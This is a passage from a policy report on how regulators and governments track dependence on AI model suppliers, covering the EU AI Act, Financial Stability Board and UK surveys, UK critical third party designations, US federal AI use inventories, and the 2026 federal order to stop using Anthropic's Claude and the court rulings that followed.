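The EU's AI Act gives some of these information flows a legal basis. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes how the Act divides duties along the supply chain. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give integrators the information they need to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. An annex lists what this information must include, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and the technical requirements for integrating it. Integrators then document the products they build. Once the rules for high-risk products apply, organisations that use these products will have to monitor them and keep their logs for at least six months. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-weight models because the developer has given up control over how people use them.

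Most of this information goes downstream, from the model developer to integrators. Article 53 does not require an integrator to tell the developer how many organisations use its product or what would happen if the product stopped. Fenmoor's vendor could meet every requirement without anyone in the chain learning about the nine analysts.

The Act places extra duties on developers whose models pose systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must assess and reduce such risks, and track and report serious incidents. When deciding whether to designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, the European Commission can consider its reach, and the Act presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This is one of the few legal provisions that count a model's customers. However, if only the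 vendor registers, a product that serves hundreds of banks may count as only one user.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to answer an integrator's request for further information within 14 days in ordinary circumstances. Those with systemic-risk models also agree to monitor them after release, for instance by collecting users' feedback. If a model may have contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must send the authorities a first report within two days of learning of its model's involvement. But an operator that bought the model through two other companies might not know who developed it, and the developer might first hear of the disruption on the news.

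Developers make little of what they do know public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers had changed the indicators and the group of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they had used, and what happened after release, including how people used the models and what effects they had.

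A low score on use can mean that a developer has not disclosed information it has, or that it never had the information. A developer could publish the number of business accounts it has in each industry, or give the figures to an authority in confidence. But it doesn't know how many of those businesses have a working backup, because it has never had a reason to ask them. A bank's supervisor can ask the bank directly whether it has one.

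## How financial authorities track dependence on AI suppliers

A supervisor, unlike any single bank, can ask many banks the same question, such as whether they have a working backup for their AI, and combine the answers. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes how much progress authorities had made on this. The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, but its decisions do not bind them.

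### What authorities ask firms

In early 2025 the Board surveyed its members on how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, usually by sending firms a questionnaire. Fewer than half collected data every year and none collected it more often, so a bank could install a fraud agent, move most of its analysts to other work and change vendors between two rounds of collection.

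The answers are also hard to combine. Some authorities used the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act or a similar one from the OECD, others had their own, and a few had none. Firms classify models differently too. A firm that adapts a developer's model may report it as third-party or as internally developed, so two banks with the same dependence can be classified differently. Most reporting is voluntary, and the firms that reply may not resemble those that don't. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey and attributed it to simple questions, but a simple questionnaire collects little of the detail that shows how a failure would spread.

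Authorities knew more about who bought AI from outside suppliers than about what would happen if those suppliers failed. Many asked firms whether they used third-party AI, but only a few asked how critical it was, and those few mostly relied on the firms' own judgement, which could be out of date. For example, Fenmoor's head of fraud might give the bank's agent the same rating as when she approved it, when twelve analysts still worked there. Even an up-to-date rating would cover only the bank's own losses, not the damage to everyone else if several banks stopped at once.

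The Board found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace their AI suppliers. Authorities generally didn't survey the suppliers, many of which are outside financial regulation. If 50 banks had the same backup supplier, an authority could therefore learn that each bank had a backup without learning whether the supplier could serve all 50 on the same day.

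### Indicators that would reveal more

The Board proposed indicators that authorities could collect from firms, existing supervisory records and public sources. The table gives examples for dependence on suppliers.

| What the authority wants to know | Examples of the proposed indicators | What they would reveal | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI comes from outside | Share of AI applications that third parties implement; share of bought software that relies on AI | Dependence on suppliers, including AI inside ordinary software | Which developer's model each product uses |
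| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers named in banks' recovery plans | Which failures would stop important work | Changes since the last update, such as staff moving |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected suppliers | How many services one failure could reach | Similar errors in models from unconnected developers |
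| Substitutability | Time and cost of switching; number of competing suppliers | How long a disruption might last | Whether alternatives could take many new customers at once |
| Systemic importance | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations rely on third-party AI; their share of the sector's assets | Whether a failure would hit firms that the system depends on | Smaller firms that provide a vital service |

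These indicators are most useful in combination. Suppose a supervisor knows only that 40 banks use the same model. If 35 use it for meeting notes and the other five could replace it within an hour, its failure would be a nuisance. If those five handle most of a country's payments and would need three months to switch, it could be a crisis.

Some of the indicators would be easy to collect. For instance, public leaderboards and price lists show whether a model has competitors of similar quality. They don't show how long Fenmoor's loan-software vendor would need to repeat its tests on old files, so estimates of switching time are worth the extra work. The share of bought software that relies on AI would be harder to measure, because a bank may not know that a vendor has added a model to its office software, but it is the only indicator in the table designed to detect such additions.

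"Closely connected" suppliers matter because one company may provide several parts of the supply chain. If a bank buys its computing and its model from different subsidiaries of one group under separate contracts, a problem at the parent company could affect both. Contracts are also an incomplete record of a firm's suppliers. The Board points out that financial firms use open-source software and pre-trained models without a formal agreement with whoever made them.

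Financial markets are a harder problem because traders who use similar models might all sell at once. The Board knew of no direct measure of this risk but suggested counting how many firms use each popular model or source of training data. This would be a useful start but would probably understate the risk, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

### The layer a supervisor measures

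The Board divides the supply chain for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. Concentration can be low in one layer and high in another. Regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. This is the Herfindahl index calculated from percentages, so a market with a single supplier scores 10,000 instead of 1.

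On this scale, Fenmoor's five products score 5 × 20² = 2,000 by vendor and 80² + 20² = 6,800 by model. A whole market would have the same scores if five vendors had equal shares and four of them used one model while the fifth used another. If all five vendors rented computers from one cloud company, the market would score 10,000 by cloud company.

All three figures are correct, but each measures the effect of a different failure. A vendor's bankruptcy would affect a fifth of the market, a fault in the shared model would affect four fifths, and a failure of the cloud company would affect all of it. A supervisor who collected only vendors' names would find only the figure of 2,000 and might conclude that the market was fairly diverse.

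The index also depends on which services the supervisor counts. If the one vendor with a different model sells software for taking meeting notes, a supervisor who counted only critical services would leave it out, and the index for models would rise to 10,000. No version of the index measures how long switching takes, so a market that scores 6,800 could recover in an afternoon or take months.

### The UK surveys of 2024 and 2026

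The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, survey firms' use of AI every two years. Their surveys are unusually informative because they ask about suppliers in more than one layer. The 2024 figures below come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Financial Stability Board's account of it, and a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The 2026 figures come from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). "Foundation models" are large pre-trained models that others adapt.

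| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI from third parties | 33% of use cases | 39% of systems |
| Newer kinds of AI | Foundation models: 17% of use cases | Generative AI: 56% of systems |
| Three largest cloud suppliers | 73% of cloud suppliers named | 79% of relationships with cloud and computing suppliers |
| Three largest model suppliers | 44% of model suppliers named | 54% of relationships with suppliers of model APIs |

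Every row points towards greater dependence, but the size of the changes is uncertain. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys. In 2026, 196 firms took part, but most of the detailed findings describe only the 105 that answered the full survey, not the whole sector. The increase from 44 to 54 per cent is suggestive at best, because the two percentages measure different things. An earlier change was larger, as the three biggest model suppliers accounted for only 18 per cent of those named in 2022.

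The concentration index also can't be calculated exactly from the combined share of three suppliers. If each had 18 per cent of the model relationships and all the other suppliers were tiny, the index would be about 970. If one of the three had almost the entire 54 per cent, the index would be about 2,900, and that supplier's failure could affect about three times as many relationships as the failure of one supplier in the first case. To tell these cases apart, a supervisor needs to know each supplier's share and, ideally, how important the work is that each relationship supports.

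The surveys give some evidence of how important third-party AI is to firms. In 2024, firms rated about 16 per cent of their third-party AI uses as highly material, meaning very important to the business. In 2026, third parties supplied 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated highly material. These figures cannot be compared directly, because the first is a share of third-party AI and the second is a share of highly material AI. According to Lewis Silkin, however, the third-party share of highly material AI rose significantly from 2024.

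Ten respondents accounted for 43 per cent of all the AI systems in the 2026 survey and 62 per cent of the highly material ones. Supervisors could therefore learn a lot by examining those ten firms closely, without sending a longer questionnaire to everyone. But they might miss a dependence that many smaller banks share. According to the Financial Stability Board, the Swiss financial regulator found in its own surveys that many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for AI.

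In the 2026 survey, firms also described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested their exit plans. An untested plan may fail for reasons that are easy to overlook on paper. Fenmoor's fraud vendor, for example, keeps a backup agent that may run on the same model as the main one.

### Agents and simulated traders

Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey in 2026, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents. Most of these agents recommended actions and left the decisions to people. Only 2 per cent of firms, or about two, had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 per cent used or planned to use agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

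This fits a judgement reached six months earlier by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, summarised it for Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". The committee asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

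Low autonomy is reassuring only if the people making the decisions can catch an agent's mistakes. An analyst who approves nearly every recommendation adds little protection, but the survey would still record the agent as supporting a human decision. Comparing the number of alerts that analysts overturn with the number of errors found later would better show whether they catch mistakes.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities, who spoke for themselves and not for the Bank. Members thought that speed, autonomy and shared points of attack could make AI agents' failures coincide within and between firms, even when the underlying models differ. They also said that suppliers often change their models at short notice, and that firms can see little of how a model's design or performance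 is changing. Some worried that an emergency stop for a faulty system could also hold up payments across the financial system.

The Bank is working with authorities abroad on simulations of trading. According to Breeden, they want to know when AI trading agents would behave alike and make a market shock worse. Researchers could, for example, put a group of agents through the same fall in prices, first with one shared model and then with different models or instructions, and count how many sell at once in each case. Nobody can make this comparison in real markets, because a crash can't be rerun with different software. The Bank may also use the simulations to test whether giving agents different objectives would reduce the danger.

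A simulation can show that herding is possible, but its results depend on how closely its agents resemble the ones firms use. They also depend on the rules of the market, as they did in the simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. Trading firms keep their instructions private, so authorities would need to obtain at least some real instructions and position limits from them before using such results to estimate the size of a risk.

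### What outages and public data reveal

An AI outage can be used to test whether traders depend on the service, a test that authorities could not ethically arrange. ChatGPT usually goes down for reasons unrelated to the stock market, so if trading changes whenever it is unavailable, a likely explanation is that some traders were relying on it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao used this idea in a 2024 working paper, which the Financial Stability Board cites as an early example of a useful method. They found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variability of returns, and bid-ask spreads (the gaps between the prices at which traders will buy and sell).

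The method measures the combined effect of many people's reliance without surveying them, so it works even if they don't know which model they use or wouldn't admit to using it. It also picks up use that employers have not approved. But it can't identify who relied on ChatGPT or whether they had an alternative. An outage at a shared supplier such as Cloudflare could stop both a brokerage's website and a chatbot, making traders look more dependent on AI than they are. Short outages may also be a poor guide to long ones, because a trader can postpone a decision for an hour more easily than for a week.

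The same approach might work for banks. If a model were unavailable for two hours and ten banks' fraud queues all grew during that time, a supervisor with the queue data could infer that they all depended on it, even though none of their files showed this. But supervisors would need frequent operating data, and most collect AI data once a year or less.

American authorities have used broader methods. In 2021 the federal banking agencies invited comments on financial institutions' use of AI and received about 100 letters from banks, technology companies, trade associations and others. The letters covered risks from third parties, but they predate ChatGPT, and firms may leave sensitive details out of public comments. The Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey is much more current. In 2025 it showed that securities and investment firms used AI more than lenders and insurers, although lenders'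 use was rising sharply. The survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly, a serious gap because a few firms may account for most of the important systems.

Patents are another public source. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications over ten years, according to the Board. The count is some indication of how much the banks invent, but it is very little help in identifying the suppliers they depend on, because a bank that bought all its AI from one supplier might file no patents.

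### Supervising the suppliers

Surveys depend on what banks know about their suppliers, but a law passed in 2023 also lets the UK oversee some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if the supplier's failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA usually recommend a company, and the Treasury then consults the company and considers the evidence before deciding, as HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* sets out. The regulators can then set and enforce rules for the designated supplier, demand information and investigate, according to HM Treasury (2024).

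The UK's rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that they apply only to companies the Treasury has designated. The first four designations took effect more than 18 months later, on 13 July 2026, and covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* that the Treasury had found that more than 65 per cent of UK organisations relied on these four for infrastructure.

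In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which brought the total to nine. The Paypers reported that this group includes suppliers of investment technology and payment services. Form3 runs its payment service on several clouds so that it can continue if one fails. The banks that use Form3 therefore depend less on any one cloud company, but they still depend on Form3.

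None of the nine designated companies is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google develops models, and the large cloud companies resell other developers' models, but their designations don't automatically cover this business. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) says oversight covers only the systemic services a company provides to finance. Designation also differs from the authorisation a bank needs to operate. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that regulators oversee only the resilience of the services. Banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers.

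Regulators could still use their power to demand information to fill a gap in the surveys. They could ask a cloud company how many UK banks use a particular hosted model through it, and how quickly it could move them to another. The company could count its direct customers, but if a bank buys through a software vendor, the company might know only the vendor. Regulators would have to combine the company's answers with the banks' own lists of vendors to find Fenmoor.

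The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In November 2025 it designated 19 technology companies as critical to finance, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group are not among the UK's nine. In January 2026 UK and EU regulators agreed to coordinate their oversight, which should help with suppliers that serve both markets.

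DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Unlike a voluntary survey, a compulsory register lets supervisors match a supplier's name across many firms. If Fenmoor were in the EU, its register would include all five of its software vendors. Supervisors would discover the shared model only if the entries traced each chain of suppliers to the developer. For the fraud agent, that chain runs through the vendor, the agent platform and the cloud company. Every entry would also have to record the developer's name in the same way.

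### The dispute over urgency

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and financial regulators, published a report on AI in finance. The committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach. It called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year, and said it was unclear why the department had been so slow to use its powers. It also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause.

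Breeden rejected the charge in her reply of 1 April. She pointed to the Bank's surveys, its meetings with firms and its guidance on managing model risk, and said Treasury officials were gathering evidence for designations. The Bank agreed that stress tests were valuable, but was including AI scenarios in its broader tests and in cyber and operational exercises. She said the Bank would keep watching adoption closely and act when justified.

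Few firms in the 2026 survey had given AI agents broad autonomy, which is consistent with the April finding that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that presented systemic risk. There is also a case for keeping the UK regime small, because regulators who tried to oversee every popular AI company would have less time for the ones that matter most. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* quotes the Treasury's intention to designate "only a small number" of suppliers.

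To act in time, the Bank of England has to notice when AI use changes, but the survey comes only every two years, and the Bank itself says the risks could grow rapidly. Meetings with firms can fill some of the gap, though they don't produce figures that supervisors can add up. Davidson (2026), in *BoE Finds More Finance Firms Challenged By AI*, reported a significant rise in the number of firms that considered AI the hardest risk to manage and the most likely to materialise. These opinions don't measure dependence, but the authorities rely on the same firms' own assessments of criticality.

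The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, was more urgent in tone than Breeden's letter three months earlier. It described a significant increase in cyber and operational risks because the most capable AI models had become better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It said this underlined the importance of putting the critical third party regime into operation. This is compatible with the April finding, which concerned how financial firms used AI, because attackers can use AI against a bank that has adopted none. But it does show that banks' slow adoption of AI was not enough to justify delaying preparations.

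By November the Treasury had met half of the committee's demand, designating the large cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. The case for adding one depends on how many firms use its models for critical work and how quickly they could switch to another developer. The published survey figures do not show either of these for any individual developer.

Incident reports may provide more frequent information. According to Legal 500, the FCA confirmed in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. If two banks reported similar faults in the same week, the FCA could look for a common cause before more banks were affected. To do so, it would need each report to name the underlying model, and Fenmoor would first have to get that name from its vendor.

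## Government inventories of AI use

Financial supervisors learn about banks' AI mainly from surveys, many of them voluntary. US federal agencies must list their own uses of AI every year and publish the entries they can legally release. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every agency to stop using products from the developer Anthropic, so agencies had to find out where they were using its models.

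### What agencies must report

The inventories began with Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020. Section 5 requires agencies to list their AI use cases and share the lists with each other and the public, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Congress later put the requirement into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, sets the details. Its current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

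A use case is one particular way an agency uses AI. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB tells agencies to list each use case, including those that use AI inside other software, from the planning stage until the year after it ends. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not submit inventories. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research.

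Agencies can also report 20 common uses in bulk by certifying that they have them. These include drafting documents, summarising reports, writing code and managing cybersecurity controls. OMB considered it impractical to require a separate entry for every commercial product.

A high-impact use always needs its own entry. The test, quoted in law firm Covington's summary *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025), is that the AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum safety practices to these uses or stop them. They labelled about 12 per cent of their 2025 entries high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They decided that another 110 entries presumed to be high-impact were not, often because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

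Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventories at the Brookings Institution, called that test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it can be hard to apply when AI informs a person who then decides. An official who reads only an AI summary of a file could honestly say that she based her decision on her own judgement.

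### More entries, and better reporting

OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 2,133 uses of AI that 41 US federal agencies had reported for 2024 as of January 2025. The total for 2025 was 3,611, about 69 per cent more. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the increase as 105 per cent because it starts from an earlier count of 1,757 for 2024.

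Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, and told FedScoop that the increase came mostly from research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA in either year, the overall increase falls to about 51 per cent. Other agencies' counts also depend on their own judgement. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that some offices are unsure what to report, and that some agencies' entries lack the identifiers needed to follow a use from one year to the next.

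Only about half (1,818) of the entries for 2025 were in service or on trial. The total also counts each entry as one use, whether it is a small trial or StateChat, the State Department's chatbot for thousands of staff. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much work would stop if a model failed.

The inventories are much better for questions about a single use. The 2023 edition revealed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service, although FedScoop noted that the entry was missing from the Justice Department's 2024 list. The 2025 edition includes two tools at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders on diversity programmes. OMB does not let an agency withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment. For each deployed high-impact use, the agency must also answer questions about testing,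 independent review and how people can appeal. Journalists and people affected by a decision can use these answers to challenge the agency.

### Could an official find a failed model?

The table compares the fields in the 2025 template with the information an OMB official would need to determine which services would stop if a widely used model failed.

| What the official needs | Closest field | What is missing |
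|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Vendor's name, if the agency bought the system | The vendor's own suppliers |
| Underlying model | None | The developer, the model and its version, unless the agency volunteers them |
| Criticality | Whether the use is high-impact | What happens to the service if the AI stops |
| Fallback | Whether there is an "appropriate fail-safe" | Which replacement the agency has and how long a switch would take |

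Agencies have to answer the question about a fail-safe only for deployed high-impact uses, so they can leave it blank for nearly nine in ten entries. Even a yes may not help the official, because a fail-safe that turns off a faulty system protects people from its mistakes but doesn't keep the work going.

The high-impact label is also a poor measure of how critical a system is to an agency, because the label depends on how much the AI influences a decision. An agency might need its cybersecurity software constantly without using it as the principal basis for any decision about the public.

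OMB's earlier templates included a field for procurement identifiers, which an analyst could have used to match an entry to a contract. The 2025 template replaces that field with one for the vendor's name, according to FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases*.

How much an inventory reveals about an AI product's suppliers depends on what the agency chooses to write. The Department of Veterans Affairs' Cybersecurity Operations Center uses a product from Andesite AI. According to the department's entry, quoted in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, Andesite uses "AWS Bedrock (via Claude Sonnet)" to help review possible security incidents. The department therefore relies on Andesite, which relies on Amazon's Bedrock service for access to Anthropic's model.

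If Claude Sonnet failed, the official could search for "Claude", find this entry and learn that the failure might affect incident reviews at Veterans Affairs. But the quoted description does not give the version of Sonnet. She would also have to ask Andesite whether it could switch to another model on Bedrock, and ask the centre whether its analysts could keep up without the tool.

If the department had given only the vendor's name, a search for "Claude" would have missed the entry. Another agency with the same product might not list it individually, because managing cybersecurity controls is one of the 20 uses that agencies can report in bulk.

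Bulk reporting leaves out detail about uses where many employees may depend on the same few products. An OMB official told a FedScoop conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. According to its *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, the Department of Energy publishes estimated licence counts for its common uses. These counts give some idea of how many people could lose a tool, but not how many could work without it.

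### The order to stop using Claude

In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

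On 27 February 2026, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also immediately barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. On 5 March, his department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products, and extended the ban to defence contracts.

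Six months is far longer than the few hours customers had when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 that June, but civilian agencies could not easily tell which deadline applied to them. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude at once, while NASA said it would meet the six-month deadline. That spring the government had still not issued instructions for carrying out Trump's post across all agencies, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

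### Finding Claude and replacing it

About half of the 20 agency inventories for 2025 that FedScoop reviewed mentioned Claude or Anthropic. FedScoop called this "almost certainly an undercount", because some agencies do not name the model and others may list only the cloud company that resells it. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although about 100 of the department's engineers were using Anthropic's products to write code. Agencies can report some uses in bulk, including writing code, which may explain the omission.

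Anthropic's head of public sector told the court in March that he knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using the company's technology, and ten more that had contracts or used it through other companies, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*. His total of 16 differs from FedScoop's count, but the two cannot be compared directly because they may cover different agencies. He may also have missed agencies that used Claude through a software vendor.

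HHS had reported more uses of AI than any other agency, but its experience shows most clearly that an inventory was not enough. It had given Claude to all its staff in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. After Trump's order, it turned off staff access and told its divisions' chief information officers to start planning. They were to concentrate on "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives" and wait for guidance before making changes. Within a few days, HHS could turn off the access it had bought directly, but finding other products that relied on Claude required a separate search.

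Several agencies then replaced Claude without much trouble. The Treasury told FedScoop that its engineers had moved easily to tools from OpenAI and Google. The Secret Service had used Claude to write code. Its chief information officer said the models were "easy to change out" because the application offered several, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service ditches Anthropic’s Claude*. He added that an agency needs to test other models in advance so that it can trust their output.

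The State Department could switch StateChat quickly because it had built the chatbot to work with several models. It moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's less up-to-date GPT-4.1, and an internal document warned that the chatbot's data now ended in May 2024, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*. Staff who asked about the previous year's elections abroad could therefore have got a worse answer, or none, even though the chatbot was working normally.

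These examples are reassuring about chatbots and coding tools, but they are weak evidence about deeper dependence. The Office of Personnel Management was still testing Claude, and of NASA's two Claude chatbots, one was a trial and the other was only planned. A federal judge also blocked Trump's order on 26 March, four weeks after he gave it, so civilian agencies did not have to finish removing Claude.

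The Department of Defense had used Claude for longer and in more sensitive work, but it is exempt from the inventory. Anthropic could not have supplied the missing information, because it can't see the department's prompts. The company also gave the court uncontradicted evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model the department has already deployed. This meant Anthropic could not suddenly withdraw the model, but it also could not repair a flaw remotely, as is the case with open-weight models.

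Defence contractors had to search their own systems because the department asked many of them to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. But the standard contract clause covers only products used "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) raises the question of whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude, or Claude inside software that the whole company uses. It suggests that some contractors may remove all of Anthropic's products to be safe. Even then, they would need to know which of their vendors' products use Claude, and files like Fenmoor's would not contain that information.

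### Two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court, and the courts reached opposite rulings.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She set aside the first designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order. Agencies may still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

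The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law behind it defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. The majority read it to cover a supplier that might manipulate how a product works, even with good intentions, and counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. The Defense Department can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

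The appeals court also accepted Hegseth's reason for removing Claude from everything at once. He preferred a "clean break" to the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing each system that used Claude. This was an argument in a lawsuit, so it is weak evidence of how long a review would have taken. Still, a department with an up-to-date record of its models and fallbacks could have considered a narrower ban with much less delay and expense.

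On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

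### What a more useful inventory would need

OMB could add fields to the inventory for the model each service uses, the model's developer, the cloud company, the time needed to switch models, and the date the agency last tested the service without its usual model. If a model failed, an official could then list every service that relies on it and first contact the agencies without a tested replacement. Agencies would need their vendors to supply some of this information and to report any change of model, because an annual inventory could be months out of date.

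Publishing the full inventory would be risky because an attacker who knew how to mislead one model could use the entries to choose targets. OMB could collect the new fields in confidence and publish the rest, since its template already lets agencies mark entries to withhold from the public. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would need a separate record that only officials with clearance could read.

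### Britain's dependence on cloud companies

Governments can also be unsure how much they rely on cloud companies, which resell many of the AI models that governments use. In October 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK parliament's science, innovation and technology committee, told Bloomberg that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft provide as much as 80 per cent of the cloud services the British government buys (interview carried by the Straits Times, *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians*, 2026). She said officials "don't know the exact level of dependence".

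Onwurah was mainly concerned about a deliberate cut-off, because experts had told her committee that the US can order American companies to withdraw services. She pointed to recent White House decisions to stop Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain. A government spokesperson replied that departments must consider the risks of relying too much on any one supplier. But if each department considers only its own contracts, nobody learns how many services would stop at the same time.

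Spending figures would not fill that gap. The committee estimates that the government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud services. The tax authority's ten-year, £473 million contract with Amazon averages about £47 million a year, or about 5 per cent of that total, but it covers managing the country's tax data. The tax, defence and health departments told Bloomberg that they keep their data in British data centres. Keeping data in Britain does not settle Onwurah's concern, because an American company could still have to stop running the service.

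Moving to another supplier is possible for some systems. In April 2026 France replaced Microsoft with Scaleway, a French company, as the host of its national health data hub. Onwurah thought Britain was unlikely to build a national competitor alone and should work with France and Germany. But European suppliers are still small. OVHcloud, another French company, had revenue of about €1 billion in 2025, compared with $128 billion for Amazon Web Services, so it might struggle to take on many government services at once. Ministers would have to choose which services to move first, and to do that they would need to know which ones could not run without their current supplier.

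## AI use by operators of critical infrastructure

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI, but no similar rule covers most of the companies that supply electricity, water and health care. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy, public health or safety. About 80 per cent of its owners and operators in the United States are private companies, according to OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things*.

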